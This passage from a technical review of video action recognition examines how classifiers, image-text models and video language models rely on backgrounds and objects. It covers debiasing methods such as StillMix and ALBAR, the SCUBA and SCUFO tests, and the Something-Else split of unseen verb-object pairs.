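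The human scores have a weakness too. Everyone saw the background-only clips first, then the body-only clips of the same videos, then the originals. This order kept the originals from giving away the answers, but people may have done better on the body-only clips because they remembered the background-only ones.

These measures can also conflict, so no single one is a safe summary of background reliance. Kobayashi and colleagues compared 13 UCF-101 actions that people find hard to recognise from shuffled frames with 13 that they recognise easily. Their standard recogniser had a Background-Only Ratio of 79.4% on the first group and 65.8% on the second, which suggests that it relied more on the background for the actions that depend on movement. But it also named the person's action in 23.6% of swapped clips in the first group and 11.7% in the second, which suggests the reverse.

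### CLIP, SigLIP 2 and video language models

In 2025, Chung and Russakovsky returned to the toolkit with Zhou to test newer kinds of model on the random swaps. They first gave each model all 400 Kinetics labels to choose from. Slow-Only, a standard classifier, predicted the person's action 11.7% of the time and the background's 26.2%. The contrastive image-text models did worse on the person's action. CLIP predicted the person's action 4.3% of the time and the background's 15.1%, and SigLIP 2 predicted the person's 4.1% of the time and the background's 20.0%.

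CLIP's errors depended heavily on where the background came from. CLIP gave the label "presenting weather forecast" to 89% of clips with a background from that class. The figure was 75% for decorating a Christmas tree, 70% for cutting pineapple and 68% for cleaning a toilet. Three of these four labels name an object that the toolkit leaves in the picture. The figure was zero for playing the clarinet, dancing ballet and washing feet. Zhou and colleagues explain that such actions have no distinctive setting. The clarinet may also have been removed along with its player. The percentages are consistent with only a few dozen clips per class.

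Zhou and colleagues gave the video language model InternVL3 five choices: the person's action, the background's action and three random labels. They scored the other models on the same five.

| Model | Frames | Person's action | Background's action | One of the three others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-Only | several | 35.8% | 55.4% | 8.8% |
| CLIP | 1 | 29.3% | 53.7% | 17.1% |
| SigLIP 2 | 1 | 25.5% | 58.9% | 15.6% |
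| InternVL3, 8 billion parameters | several | 40.3% | 48.8% | 10.9% |
| InternVL3, 78 billion parameters | several | 45.7% | 48.4% | 5.9% |

Every model favoured the background, although the larger InternVL3 came close to a tie. Zhou and colleagues conclude that video language models rely less on the background than the other kinds of model. The comparison with CLIP and SigLIP 2 is unfair in one respect, because those two saw only the middle frame of each clip. Slow-Only is a better comparison, and InternVL3's advantage over it is smaller. Slow-Only also learned from Kinetics, where the usual pairings of actions and settings are strongest, and the swaps use the same labels.

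Zhou and colleagues varied the size of InternVL3 and the number of frames separately. Larger versions named the person's action more often and the background's action about as often. Between the smaller and larger models in the table, the score for the person's action rose by 5.4 points and the score for the background's action fell by only 0.5. Most of the gain therefore came from fewer random wrong answers.

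Adding frames raised the person's score and lowered the background's. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to movement, and it fits the small effect of frame count in the 2022 results. But more frames also give more views of the person's posture, and so a better chance of a clear one. Shuffling the frames would have helped to separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't report that test.

### Telling the model to ignore the background

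The next experiment used GPT-4o mini, another video language model, and changed only the wording of the question. Each question had the same kind of five answer choices.

| Prompt | Person's action | Background's action | One of the three others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral: "What is the action being performed?" | 39.1% | 51.4% | 9.5% |
| Neutral, with each choice starting "a video of a human..." | 33.9% | 46.7% | 19.4% |
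| Look only at the person | 40.9% | 47.0% | 12.1% |
| Look only at the background | 35.8% | 53.0% | 11.2% |
| Best automatically written prompt | 46.7% | 41.6% | 11.8% |

The hand-written instructions had little effect. Even when told to look only at the background, the model answered with the person's action more than a third of the time. Changing the wording of the choices lowered the background error by 4.75 points, but it also lowered the person's score by about five, as the model picked a random wrong label more often. (The paper attributes the 4.75-point drop to the prompt about the person, but that prompt's drop was 4.4 points.) A lower background error is therefore an improvement only if the person's score doesn't fall with it.

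GPT-4.1 wrote the automatic prompts over 20 rounds, each time proposing a question and receiving its scores on a quarter of the clips. The best prompt instructed the model to ignore where the video takes place. It lowered the background error by 9.85 points, and the model then chose the person's action more often than the background's.

The 20 scores for the person's action fall into two groups, ten between 39% and 41% and ten between 45% and 47%. All eight prompts that open with "Ignore" or "Disregard" are in the higher group, along with only two of the other twelve. Zhou and colleagues admit that the prompts didn't improve steadily from one attempt to the next. The gain seems to come from a particular kind of wording, and it may not carry over to another model. Even with the best prompt, the model answered with the background's action on two clips in five.

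### Cutting the background away

Zhou and colleagues also tried to fix the classifier. They trained several versions of Slow-Only from scratch on 24,668 clips from the 50 Kinetics classes that occur in Mimetics.

One version took only the segmented person as input, and the other three also used the original video. Two of those three processed the original and segmented videos in separate branches, then combined the results by adding or stacking them. The third, called Weighted Focus, learned a weight that increased the person's influence and reduced the background's, or the reverse. Zhou and colleagues trained each version again on twice as much data, making the extra half by pasting the people onto unrelated photographs of places.

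| Version | Ordinary clips | Person's action on swaps | Background's action on swaps | The same three scores after training with pasted clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-Only | 49.9% | 9.6% | 23.4% | 46.6%, 14.7%, 14.4% |
| Person only | 23.5% | 23.3% | 2.1% | 23.3%, 21.9%, 2.2% |
| Two branches, added | 52.2% | 12.8% | 20.4% | 39.7%, 24.3%, 7.7% |
| Two branches, stacked | 51.5% | 12.8% | 19.8% | 43.0%, 23.2%, 8.6% |
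| Weighted Focus | 52.0% | 12.8% | 19.6% | 23.9%, 22.5%, 1.9% |

The person-only version scored about the same on ordinary and swapped clips, as expected, and chose the background's action at about the chance rate (2%). But it lost 26 points on ordinary clips. Unlike the low Human-Only Ratios of 2022, this loss can't come from unfamiliar pictures, because the network had trained on cut-out people. The cut-outs lacked useful information. In Weinzaepfel and Rogez's experiment, a network that kept a whole box around each person lost only about 9 points. That network had more training data and 400 labels, so the two losses aren't directly comparable, but held objects and the nearby setting probably account for a good part of the difference.

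*Can masking background and object reduce static bias for zero-shot action recognition?* (2025) reports a similar trade-off for CLIP-based models. Masking the background lowered their accuracy on Kinetics-400 but raised it on Mimetics.

The three combined versions gained about two points on ordinary clips and three on swapped ones, so a segmented copy of the person helps a little on both. Adding the pasted training clips raised the person's score much further but lowered scores on ordinary clips by 3 to 28 points, except in the person-only version, which had no background input. Weighted Focus lost the most, and its scores became almost identical to those of the person-only version, so it had apparently learned to ignore the background entirely.

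## Training recognisers to ignore static cues, and what it costs

The person-only network that Zhou and colleagues trained relied less on the background but lost 26 points on ordinary clips. Other researchers keep the whole picture and change the training so that static cues stop being useful, which they call debiasing. Debiasing also tests whether reliance on static cues holds a recogniser back, because if it does, removing that reliance should help on new tasks.

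### Hiding the scene from the network

Choi and colleagues trained two versions of a 3D convolutional network on about 76,000 clips from 200 Kinetics classes, one in the ordinary way and one with two additions to the training, and then adapted both to other datasets.

The first addition penalises the network if its features reveal the scene. It works like the scene part of SMAD, which Duan and colleagues developed later, and its loss has half the weight of the action loss. An extra classifier predicts the scene from the main network's features, and a gradient reversal layer between the two flips the sign of the gradients passing back to the main network. The same error therefore trains the classifier to recognise the scene and the main network to make the scene harder to recognise.

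The second addition uses clips in which a filled box covers each person. Without the person, the network should be unsure of the action. Choi and colleagues measure this with the entropy

H = −Σ p_k log p_k

where p_k is the probability that the network gives to label k. Entropy is zero when the network is certain and highest when all 200 labels are equally likely. Training alternates between ordinary clips, on which the network learns the action while hiding the scene, and masked clips, on which it learns to raise the entropy.

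The extra classifier's accuracy on scenes fell from 29.7% to 2.9%, so the features contained much less information about the scene. They still contained some, because guessing would give 0.3%. Choi and colleagues then retrained both versions of the network on three datasets, including HMDB-51, which has 6,766 clips from films and the web.

| New task | Ordinary first training | Debiased first training | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
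|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMDB-51 | 53.6% | 56.7% | 3.1 | 7% |
| UCF-101 | 83.5% | 84.5% | 1.0 | 6% |
| Diving48 (original labels) | 18.0% | 20.5% | 2.5 | 3% |

Debiasing helped modestly on all three datasets. On HMDB-51, the scene penalty alone added 2.6 points and the masked clips alone added 1.5, compared with 3.1 for the two together. Results on two related tasks improved by similar amounts. Mean average precision for finding when actions happen in long videos rose from 36.7 to 38.2, and for locating the person who performs them it rose from 32.5 to 34.5.

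Choi and colleagues argue that debiasing helps more when the new dataset has less scene bias, as measured by the RESOUND formula. Across seven splits of the data, they found a correlation of −0.896 between scene bias and relative gain (the gain divided by the original accuracy). This makes sense, because a network that relies on scenes can still do well on UCF-101.

However, the seven splits come from only three datasets, and the pattern depends on how one measures the gain. Diving48 shows the largest relative improvement, 14%, because its 2.5-point gain is divided by a low baseline. But HMDB-51 gained the most percentage points, and Diving48 had the smallest share of its errors removed.

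A later test of the method by Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), reported in the supplementary material to their own debiasing paper, was less favourable. They applied it to three newer networks trained on Kinetics-400, and accuracy on ordinary clips fell by 1.1 to 2.1 points. On ARAS, which contains real videos of actions in rare scenes, two networks did worse and the third stayed level. All three also did worse when the researchers froze them and trained a new final classifier for HMDB-51. Choi and colleagues had retrained the whole network at that stage, so a debiased network might still be a better starting point for full retraining, even if its features are less useful without it.

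### Blending still frames into the video

Debiasing the scene leaves the cues on the person. Li and colleagues give the examples of swimsuits for swimming and guitars for playing the guitar. Such cues are hard to cut out because the same pixels show the movement. Their method, StillMix, doesn't need to locate the cue:

1. Train a separate network to name the action from a single frame, so that it can learn only static cues.
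2. Use this network to build a bank of 4,096 training frames for which it is confident of its answer.
3. Blend a random frame from the bank into every frame of a training clip, usually at about half strength, and keep the clip's label.

A clip of someone jumping might then have a faint golf course over it but keep the label "jump". Because the golf course can appear with any label, it no longer predicts golf. The still frame adds no movement, so the clip keeps its original movement. Training the separate network adds about 8% to the training time.

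### Passing SCUBA and failing SCUFO

Li and colleagues built two tests from clips in HMDB-51, UCF-101 and Kinetics-400. For SCUBA, they put the person in front of a still image, which could be a photograph of a place, a computer-generated scene or a pattern of wavy stripes. For SCUFO, they repeated one frame of each SCUBA clip so that nothing moves. A recogniser can classify SCUFO clips correctly only by using the person's appearance, such as posture, clothing or a held object.

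Paid viewers confirmed that the SCUBA clips still show the labelled action for 96% of clips from UCF-101, 86% from HMDB-51 and 85% from Kinetics. These figures are not comparable with a model's accuracy, because confirming a label is easier than choosing one from a list of 400.

Li and colleagues treat a high score on SCUBA and a low score on SCUFO as good. Their combined measure, contrasted accuracy, is the share of clips that a model gets right in the SCUBA version and wrong in the SCUFO version. They also made a test with conflicting cues, in which a frozen person from a clip of another action appears beside the moving one.

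The table gives results on HMDB-51 for Swin-T, a small video transformer pretrained on Kinetics. FAME is an older method that pastes the moving part of a training clip onto other backgrounds. The ALBAR rows are from Fioresi and colleagues.

| Training | Ordinary clips | SCUBA | SCUFO | Contrasted accuracy | Conflicting cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9% | 43.9% | 20.5% | 27.8% | 36.6% |
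| FAME | 73.8% | 51.4% | 26.9% | 29.7% | 39.6% |
| StillMix | 74.8% | 51.8% | 13.4% | 40.3% | 47.4% |
| ALBAR | 72.8% | 53.5% | 1.5% | 53.2% | 48.1% |
| ALBAR, adversarial loss only | 72.6% | 42.3% | 0.0% | 42.3% | 32.8% |

FAME gained 7.5 points on SCUBA, but its contrasted accuracy rose by only 1.8 points, so most of the extra correct answers were on clips that the network could also recognise from one frozen frame. Training on swapped backgrounds makes the background useless as a cue, but the network can then rely on the next easiest one, the person's appearance. StillMix gained about as much on SCUBA, while its score on SCUFO fell.

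Small differences in the SCUBA column, such as ALBAR's 1.7-point lead over StillMix, mean little because the clips come from only 256 original videos in 21 of the 51 classes.

On HMDB-51, StillMix raised the contrasted accuracy of TSM, an older network pretrained only on still images, from 6.5% to 33.1%. Using random frames instead of the chosen ones still gave 31.2%, so the choice of frames adds only about two points. Keeping the clip's label is essential. When Li and colleagues blended the labels in the same proportion as the pictures, contrasted accuracy fell to 5.1%.

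### A measure that rewards wrong answers

Fioresi and colleagues' method, ALBAR, penalises the network directly for recognising an action without movement. For each training clip, they make a still version by repeating one frame, and they give both versions to the same network. The network then minimises

L = L_action − L_still − 4H + 10G

where L_action and L_still are its errors on the normal and still versions, H is the entropy of its answer to the still one, and G measures how strongly its output reacts to small changes in the still version. The second term rewards wrong answers on still clips, the third rewards unsure ones, and the fourth keeps the training stable.

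The third term is meant to close a loophole in the second. With only the second term added, the network scored zero on SCUFO, whereas guessing among 51 labels would score about 2%. Fioresi and colleagues explain that the network still learned the static cues, then confidently gave a wrong label when the clip didn't move. Its contrasted accuracy was 42.3%, compared with 27.8% from ordinary training, although it recognised slightly fewer SCUBA clips. A higher contrasted accuracy therefore doesn't always mean better recognition.

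The full method has less of this fault, since it also improved on SCUBA. But its main gain, about 12 points over StillMix in contrasted accuracy, comes almost entirely from failing more often on SCUFO. That is an odd goal for a recogniser, because a person can name archery from a still picture of an archer with a drawn bow. A model that names it from both the still and the video gets no credit in contrasted accuracy.

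The test with conflicting cues is fairer, because the moving person determines the right answer. StillMix and ALBAR both gained about 11 points on it. Li and colleagues also ran a version with only two possible labels, one for the moving person and one for the frozen person. On HMDB-51, the ordinarily trained network predicted the moving person's action 85.0% of the time, and StillMix raised this to 92.5%. The network therefore already favoured movement without StillMix when the background was only stripes.

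Fioresi and colleagues also found a fault in the UCF-101 version of SCUBA. Li and colleagues had cut people out with boxes instead of outlines, which left some snow around a skier, for example. With outlines, the score of an ordinarily trained Swin-T fell from 42.3% to 18.8%, although outlines may also remove some objects. ALBAR's contrasted accuracy was below StillMix's on the old clips (47.9% against 54.9%) and slightly above it on the new ones (26.2% against 24.4%). The correction favours ALBAR, which is Fioresi and colleagues' own method, but the snow is visible in the old clips.

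### When the context is good evidence

Debiasing assumes that a recogniser works better when it ignores static cues. Fioresi and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation of ALBAR, which treats all static information as useless. If pools make swimming more likely in the videos a system will process, seeing the pool could only help a recogniser that used all its evidence well. Yet Choi and colleagues' second addition trains the network to make uncertain predictions when the pool is visible but the swimmer is hidden.

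Removing static information too aggressively also makes recognisers worse at recognising movement. Fioresi and colleagues varied the weight of ALBAR's penalty for recognising still clips. Doubling it lowered accuracy on ordinary HMDB-51 clips from 73.2% to 67.8% and on SCUBA from 53.2% to 44.5%. Quadrupling it lowered accuracy to 51.5% and 27.8%, respectively. A network probably needs some of the same features to recognise a posture and to track how it changes.

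The method of Kobayashi and colleagues had a clearer drawback. They trained a video transformer alongside a second network that could learn only from static cues, and trained the two networks' features to be statistically independent. Some versions also hid the scene, as Choi and colleagues did. On the 32 Kinetics actions that depend on frame order, ordinary training scored 80.9% and the six debiased versions scored between 69.5% and 78.0%. On clips with swapped backgrounds, the debiased versions named the person's action 14.4% to 16.1% of the time, compared with 9.6% for ordinary training. On all of UCF-101, they scored 0.2 to 2.9 points lower than ordinary training.

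Surprisingly, the loss was larger on actions that depend on movement, where debiasing should help most. This may be because the transformer had already trained on Kinetics, so the static cues it had learned fitted these clips especially well.

Bae and colleagues object that debiased networks discard the scene, even though a user may want to know both that people are dancing and that they are on a football field. Their network, DEVIAS, keeps two summaries of each video. The action summary learns from action labels and rough outlines of people, and the scene summary learns from a place-recognition network. The two summaries compete for parts of the picture, and the scenes in some training clips are swapped.

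On UCF-101, DEVIAS scored 40.0% on SCUBA, compared with 16.1% for ordinary training, but its accuracy on ordinary clips was lower, at 90.1% compared with 92.9%. On Kinetics it improved on both, from 45.2% to 54.8% on SCUBA and from 76.8% to 77.3% on ordinary clips. A plain transformer trained on augmented clips reached 52.5% on the Kinetics SCUBA clips, so most of the SCUBA gain there didn't need the two summaries.

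Debiasing seems to discard little information about the scene, despite complaints that it does. A simple classifier, trained on each network's features to name the place, had the right answer among its first five guesses 62.9% of the time on UCF-101 with ordinary training and 62.7% with FAME. A network trained on scenes scored 72.0%. The first two networks lacked scene information mostly because they had learned only from action labels. FAME's swapped backgrounds did not remove that information, so its higher SCUBA scores probably come from using the scene less.

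Objects are harder to classify as good or bad evidence. *Interaction-Aware Scene Debiasing for Action Recognition* (2025) introduces InteractionCutMix, which moves a person to a new background along with the objects they are handling. The paper reports better results than earlier methods on UCF-101, HMDB-51 and 100 Kinetics classes, and argues that objects help to distinguish similar movements. Keeping the objects avoids the coffee mug problem of the Human-centric Analysis Toolkit, but preserves the kind of cue that SCUFO counts against a model.

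*InstrAct* (2026) treats objects in instructional videos as a shortcut and tries to make the network learn the action instead. It combines a cleaned subset of HowTo100M with a component for extracting the action and a way of aligning sequences that run at different speeds.

### Gains on altered clips and on real ones

The table shows how many points Swin-T gained or lost on Kinetics relative to ordinary training.

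| Method | Ordinary clips | SCUBA | ARAS (real rare scenes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues' method | −1.7 | +0.6 | +0.1 |
| FAME | −0.1 | +7.1 | +0.2 |
| StillMix | −0.1 | +2.4 | +2.3 |
| ALBAR | −0.6 | +1.8 | +2.2 |
| ALBAR with StillMix | 0.0 | +3.6 | +2.6 |

The first three rows come from Li and colleagues and the last two from Fioresi and colleagues, whose ordinary network was weaker (68.1% against 74.0%). When Fioresi and colleagues ran StillMix, it lost 0.9 points on ordinary clips and gained 1.6 on ARAS, so one-point differences between rows are not reliable.

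Accuracy on ordinary clips falls much less than it did when Zhou and colleagues cut the background away. The gains on real videos are also small, as two points on ARAS amount to about 20 clips. FAME gained the most on SCUBA but almost nothing on ARAS, so a better score on pasted clips is weak evidence of better recognition in unusual real places. FAME also trains on clips with pasted people, which may help it handle SCUBA's artificial look.

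Transfer to new tasks tests more directly whether reliance on static cues holds recognisers back. Li and colleagues froze TSM after training it on Kinetics and trained a new final classifier for HMDB-51. StillMix raised the score from 66.7% to 70.1%. But Mixup, a general technique that blends pairs of clips and their labels without targeting static cues, also raised it, to 68.7%. In three other transfers between collections, Mixup gave about half of StillMix's gain. When Swin-T was transferred from Kinetics to HMDB-51, StillMix added only 0.7 points.

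ALBAR's gains on other tasks were uneven. After training on HMDB-51, it raised the score for spotting unusual events in surveillance video from 82.4 to 84.9, where guessing scores 50. The score for finding when actions happen in long videos rose only from 54.9 to 55.2.

More and better training data often helped more than debiasing. TSM scored 15.0% on the HMDB-51 version of SCUBA after pretraining on still images and 38.0% after pretraining on Kinetics. Kinetics made the network more robust to new backgrounds even though its actions and settings are strongly linked. Li and colleagues suggest that Kinetics is large enough to contain a reasonable balance of static cues. They also tested the network that Choi and colleagues had published, which scored 20.5%, but it had trained on about a third as many clips.

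UniformerV2, a much stronger network that starts from CLIP, scored 88.1% on Kinetics and 81.8% on ARAS with ordinary training. The best debiased Swin-T in Li and colleagues' tests reached 62.5% on ARAS. Adding StillMix raised UniformerV2's ARAS score by 1.4 points. UniformerV2 also scored 44.4% on SCUFO, so a recogniser can do well in unusual real scenes while still recognising many actions from a single frame. When a frozen person from another action appeared in HMDB-51 clips, UniformerV2 scored 34.1%, below the ordinary Swin-T's 36.6%, although it was nine points better on the original clips.

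## Something-Else: familiar verbs with objects they were not paired with in training

Materzynska and colleagues made Something-Else by dividing the clips of Something-Something, whose crowd workers chose their own objects, into new training and test sets that share no verb-object pair. They left the clips themselves unchanged, whereas FAME and StillMix alter the training clips and SCUBA alters the test clips.

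### Swapping the objects

The researchers listed the objects that appear in more than 100 clips and divided them into two groups, A and B. They also divided the 174 action labels at random into groups 1 and 2, but kept closely related labels, such as moving something up and moving something down, in the same group. The 54,919 training clips show group 1 actions with A objects and group 2 actions with B objects. The 57,876 test clips show the opposite combinations.

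Suppose, for example, that dropping is in verb group 1, covering is in verb group 2, cups are in object group A and books are in object group B.

| | Cup (A) | Book (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping (1) | Training | Test |
| Covering (2) | Test | Training |

In a simplified version of the split with two verbs and two objects, all four occur in training, but a recogniser that has learned to predict "dropping" whenever it detects a cup will mislabel every test clip that shows a cup. In the real split, an object is not tied to a single verb, but its verbs come from one half of the labels in training and from the other half in the test. A recogniser can therefore lose accuracy because a pair is new to it, or because it has learned a link between objects and verbs that the split itself created. The reversal makes the test harder than one that only introduces new pairs.

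By Materzynska and colleagues' definition, both groups of objects occur in training, but with different verbs than in the test. Some later papers describe the split differently. *Multimodal Distillation for Egocentric Action Recognition* (2023) calls the test objects "strictly novel", and the thesis *Bridging Modalities and Transferring Knowledge* (2025) describes the training and test objects as distinct. The recogniser doesn't have to name the object, unlike in Sth-com, a test that *C2C* (2024) built from this split.

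### Why the control is a shuffle

The original split of Something-Something has 168,913 training clips, about three times as many as Something-Else, and different test clips. A lower score on Something-Else could therefore be due to less training data. To rule this out, Materzynska and colleagues shuffled all the Something-Else clips and divided them again, keeping the same number of training clips but allowing verb-object pairs from training to appear in the test.

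I3D, the network that Xie and colleagues tested on reversed clips, scored 61.7% on the shuffled split and 46.8% on Something-Else. In one example, it correctly labelled a clip as "taking something out of something" when the verb and object had been paired in training, but labelled the same action as "poking a hole into something soft" when they had not.

The size of the drop depends heavily on the control. I3D scored 61.7% on the shuffled split, which gives a drop of 14.9 points, but 55.5% on the original division, which would have given a drop of 8.7. It did better on the shuffled split despite having a third as many training clips, probably because clips with common objects are easier. The original division keeps all of a worker's clips on one side, but Materzynska and colleagues don't describe doing this when they shuffled. If they didn't, some of the 61.7% may come from rooms and objects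 that I3D had seen in training.

### A network that gets only boxes

Materzynska and colleagues also built the Spatial-Temporal Interaction Network (STIN), which gets the positions of things but not their appearance. It works in four steps:

1. A detector draws a box around each hand and object in every frame. It has only two categories, "hand" and "object", so it gives no information about the kind of object.
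2. A tracker links the boxes that belong to the same thing across frames.
3. STIN takes four numbers for each box: the two coordinates of its centre, its height and its width. Within each frame, it combines each box with the average of the others, which captures, for example, where the hand is relative to the cup.
4. It then combines the results for each box over time, averages over the boxes and picks a label.

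The network has to recognise the action from movement and arrangement, a little like a viewer of Johansson's films of moving dots. To train and test it under ideal conditions, annotators drew about 17 million boxes by hand on 180,049 clips.

Two other groups have repeated the comparison with a shuffled split. Kim, Jones and Hager (2021), in *Motion Guided Attention Fusion to Recognize Interactions from Videos*, added SlowFast, a network that processes video at two frame rates, and their own small network that uses only box positions. *A Grammatical Compositional Model for Video Action Detection* (2023) added a new run of STIN and another model of box positions, called GCM.

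| Model | Input | Shuffled split | Something-Else | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | Colour frames | 61.7% | 46.8% | 14.9 |
| SlowFast | Colour frames | 64.9% | 49.6% | 15.3 |
| STIN | Box positions | 54.0% | 47.1% | 6.9 |
| STIN, 2023 run | Box positions | 55.4% | 49.7% | 5.7 |
| Kim and colleagues' small network | Box positions | 55.1% | 52.3% | 2.8 |
| GCM | Box positions | 56.8% | 51.3% | 5.5 |

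STIN also lost accuracy, although it can't use colour or texture to tell a cup from a stapler. The shape and movement of a box partly reveal what the object is, since a pen is long and thin, and people handle heavy things differently from light ones. But the networks that used only boxes lost less accuracy, between 3 and 7 points, compared with about 15 for the two that used colour frames.

On Something-Else, STIN led I3D by only 0.3 points, practically a tie. Marking each box as a hand, an object or empty raised STIN to 51.3%, a clear lead, but Materzynska and colleagues give no shuffled score for that version. Kim and colleagues list the basic version's shuffled score of 54.0% alongside the best version's 51.4% on Something-Else, so STIN appears to drop 2.6 points, although the basic version dropped 6.9.

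STIN's strengths and weaknesses fit its design. It beat I3D by the most on actions that move objects, such as putting and taking, and trailed it by the most on actions that change the objects themselves, such as poking and tearing.

### The boxes have to come from somewhere

All of STIN's scores so far used hand-drawn boxes. With boxes from the detector, basic STIN fell from 47.1% to 34.1% and its best version reached 37.2%, nearly ten points below I3D. STIN's advantage on Something-Else therefore depended on hand-drawn boxes.

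Hand-drawn boxes are more accurate, but they also show which things on a cluttered table matter, because annotators drew them only around hands and the objects involved in the action. *Simultaneous Detection and Interaction Reasoning for Object-Centric Action Recognition* (2024) measured how much this information helps. Its model scored 66.8% with boxes it found itself, 69.7% when it was also given just the number of hand-drawn boxes in each frame, and 72.3% when the hand-drawn boxes were used to choose among its own.

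Detected boxes can still improve a colour network's predictions. Averaging the predictions of I3D and the best version of STIN gave 51.5%, compared with 46.8% for I3D alone. Some of that gain may be the usual benefit of combining two different networks, but STIN was so much weaker than I3D that its predictions must have contained information that I3D's lacked.

### Training on one object, and learning from a few examples

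In a more extreme experiment, Materzynska and colleagues trained only on clips in which the object being handled was a box. That left 6,560 training clips for 166 actions, about 40 each. They tested on the remaining clips, about 170,000, which showed all other kinds of object.

The few-shot split tests whether a network can learn new actions from a few clips. The researchers trained each network on 112,397 clips of 88 actions. They then froze everything except the final layer and trained that layer on 5 or 10 clips of each of the other 86 actions. The test clips for these new actions never show an object from those few examples.

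| Model | Trained on boxes only | 5 examples per new action | 10 examples per new action |
|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 14.7% | 21.8% | 26.7% |
| STIN, detected boxes | 20.3% | 17.7% | 20.7% |
| STIN, hand-drawn boxes | 28.5% | 27.7% | 33.5% |

The first column uses STIN with the hand-or-object marker, and the other two use its best version. STIN kept its lead with detected boxes only when training used a single kind of object. This supports the idea that I3D had tied the actions to the look of the containers. But 6,560 clips is also very few for a network that learns from raw pixels, and a network that gets four numbers per box may need fewer examples. A training set of the same size with mixed objects would have separated the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report one.

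It is similarly unclear how much the new objects lower the few-shot scores, because the actions are also new and there is no control with familiar objects. I3D scored 73.6% on the 88 actions from the first stage, compared with 70.2% for STIN's best version with hand-drawn boxes, and fell behind only on the new actions.

### Scores since then

Scores on Something-Else have risen a lot since 2020, with and without boxes.

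*Object-Region Video Transformers* (2021) introduces ORViT, which adds information from boxes to Motionformer, a video transformer. To check that the boxes caused the gain, the researchers replaced them with random ones, and the score fell from 69.7% to 60.7%, almost the same as Motionformer's 60.2% without boxes. *Look, Remember and Reason* (2023) trained a small language model with a video component to track objects as well as name the action. It scored 62.0%, compared with 50.1% without the tracking training. Video-ChatGPT, a much larger model, scored 38.6% after training on the same task. *Modelling Spatio-Temporal Interactions For Compositional Action Recognition* (Rajendiran, Roy and Fernando, 2023) reports the highest score, using a model that combines the paths of hands and objects with features from a video transformer.

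| Model | Boxes used in the test | Something-Else |
|---|---|---|
| I3D | None | 46.8% |
| Motionformer | None | 60.2% |
| *Look, Remember and Reason* | None | 62.0% |
| MViTv2, another video transformer | None | 63.3% |
| Kim and colleagues' combined model | Detected | 61.2% |
| *Simultaneous Detection and Interaction Reasoning* | Detected | 66.8% |
| Kim and colleagues' combined model | Hand-drawn | 68.0% |
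| ORViT | Hand-drawn | 69.7% |
| Rajendiran and colleagues | Apparently hand-drawn | 84.8% |

The scores come from different papers, so small differences mean little. The ORViT paper lists I3D at 42.8%, four points below the figure Materzynska and colleagues report.

Better general-purpose networks account for much of the progress. MViTv2, which uses no boxes, beats I3D by more than 16 points. On the few-shot split, it scored 32.7% with five examples, close to the 33.3% that ORViT reached with boxes. The 2024 model added detected boxes to MViTv2 and gained 3.5 points. Kim and colleagues' model scored nearly seven points higher with hand-drawn boxes than with detected ones.

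Rajendiran and colleagues' 84.8% is unusually high. Their network scored 53.3% from the hands and objects alone, and Motionformer, from which they took the video component, scores 60.2% by itself. ORViT reached about 74% on the original division of Something-Something, with hand-drawn boxes and three times as many training clips. Rajendiran and colleagues credit their design, which uses the paths of the hands and objects to determine which parts of the video the network focuses on.

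### Whether the drop has shrunk

None of these higher scores comes with a score on the shuffled split. The latest shuffled-split scores seem to be from 2023, for models that use only boxes, and the latest for a network that uses colour frames is SlowFast's from 2021. A rise from 47% to 85% could mean that networks now depend less on familiar pairs, or that they have improved overall but still lose as much accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

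*Object-Region Video Transformers* and *Look, Remember and Reason* list a "base" score beside the Something-Else score. The base score comes from the first stage of the few-shot split, which has 88 labels instead of 174 and twice as many training clips, so it should not be mistaken for the control. I3D, for example, has a base score of 73.6% and a Something-Else score of 42.8%, but this gap of about 31 points is weak evidence about the effect of unfamiliar pairs.

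More networks have results on the original split, but comparing against it probably understates the drop. By this measure, I3D lost 8.7 points and Motionformer lost 6.3 (from 66.5% to 60.2%). If Motionformer also gained about six points from a shuffled split, as I3D did, its real drop would be about 12 points, only slightly smaller than I3D's.

*Multimodal Distillation for Egocentric Action Recognition* makes the same comparison for three kinds of input. A network that used colour frames scored 60.3% on the original division and 51.8% on Something-Else, and one that used detected boxes fell from 47.9% to 41.4%. A network that used optical flow scored almost the same on both, 49.3% and 49.0%, even though Something-Else has a third as many training clips and changes the verb-object pairs between training and test. The researchers then trained a network on colour frames to imitate the average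 predictions of all three. It scored 63.0% on the original division and 59.1% on Something-Else, a gap less than half that of the first colour-frame network, and it needed only colour frames in the test.

The only combined model with a proper control was tested on a different dataset, of furniture-assembly videos. Kim and colleagues divided these videos in the same way, with six verbs to choose from, and tested models on both the mixed and the swapped versions. Averaged over verbs, SlowFast's accuracy fell from 48.8% on the mixed version to 29.4% on the swapped one, while the combined model's fell from 49.1% to 37.6%. Over all clips, the drops were similar, from 72.9% to 54.7% for SlowFast and from 72.4% to 55.6% for the combined model. Adding box information therefore helped mostly with the rarer verbs.

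*Reachability Is Not Generalization* (2026) applies the same idea to other splits. On one set of assembly videos, it reports 49.0% for seen verb-object pairs and 23.3% for unseen ones, in a task that also requires naming the object.

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *TraCE*, used the object annotations from Something-Else to divide a subset of Something-Something that focuses on the direction of movement, so that no kind of object occurs in both training and testing. A standard video network scored 89.5% on this split, and a version of their own model that used only the paths of moving points scored 94.4%. The standard network scored 86.6% on the ordinary version of the subset, which contains different clips, so there is no sign that new objects hurt it. This may be because an object reveals little about direction, as people push cups to the left as readily as to the right. These scores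 are not comparable with those on the 174 labels of Something-Else.

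## Sth-com and EK100-com: naming both verb and object of an unseen pair

A recogniser can do well on Something-Else without identifying the object, because the 174 labels don't name it. *C2C* therefore describes that test as ordinary verb classification with a skewed choice of training clips. It proposes a harder task, zero-shot compositional action recognition, in which the model must name both the verb and the object, including for unseen pairs. For example, a model trained on clips of people closing boxes and opening bags should recognise someone closing a bag.

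Debiasing methods that lower a network's reliance on objects by making objects less useful to it won't work here, because the network has to name the object as well as the verb. It has to recognise a drawer, for example, and use the movement to tell whether someone is opening or closing it.

### Most of the possible pairs have no clips

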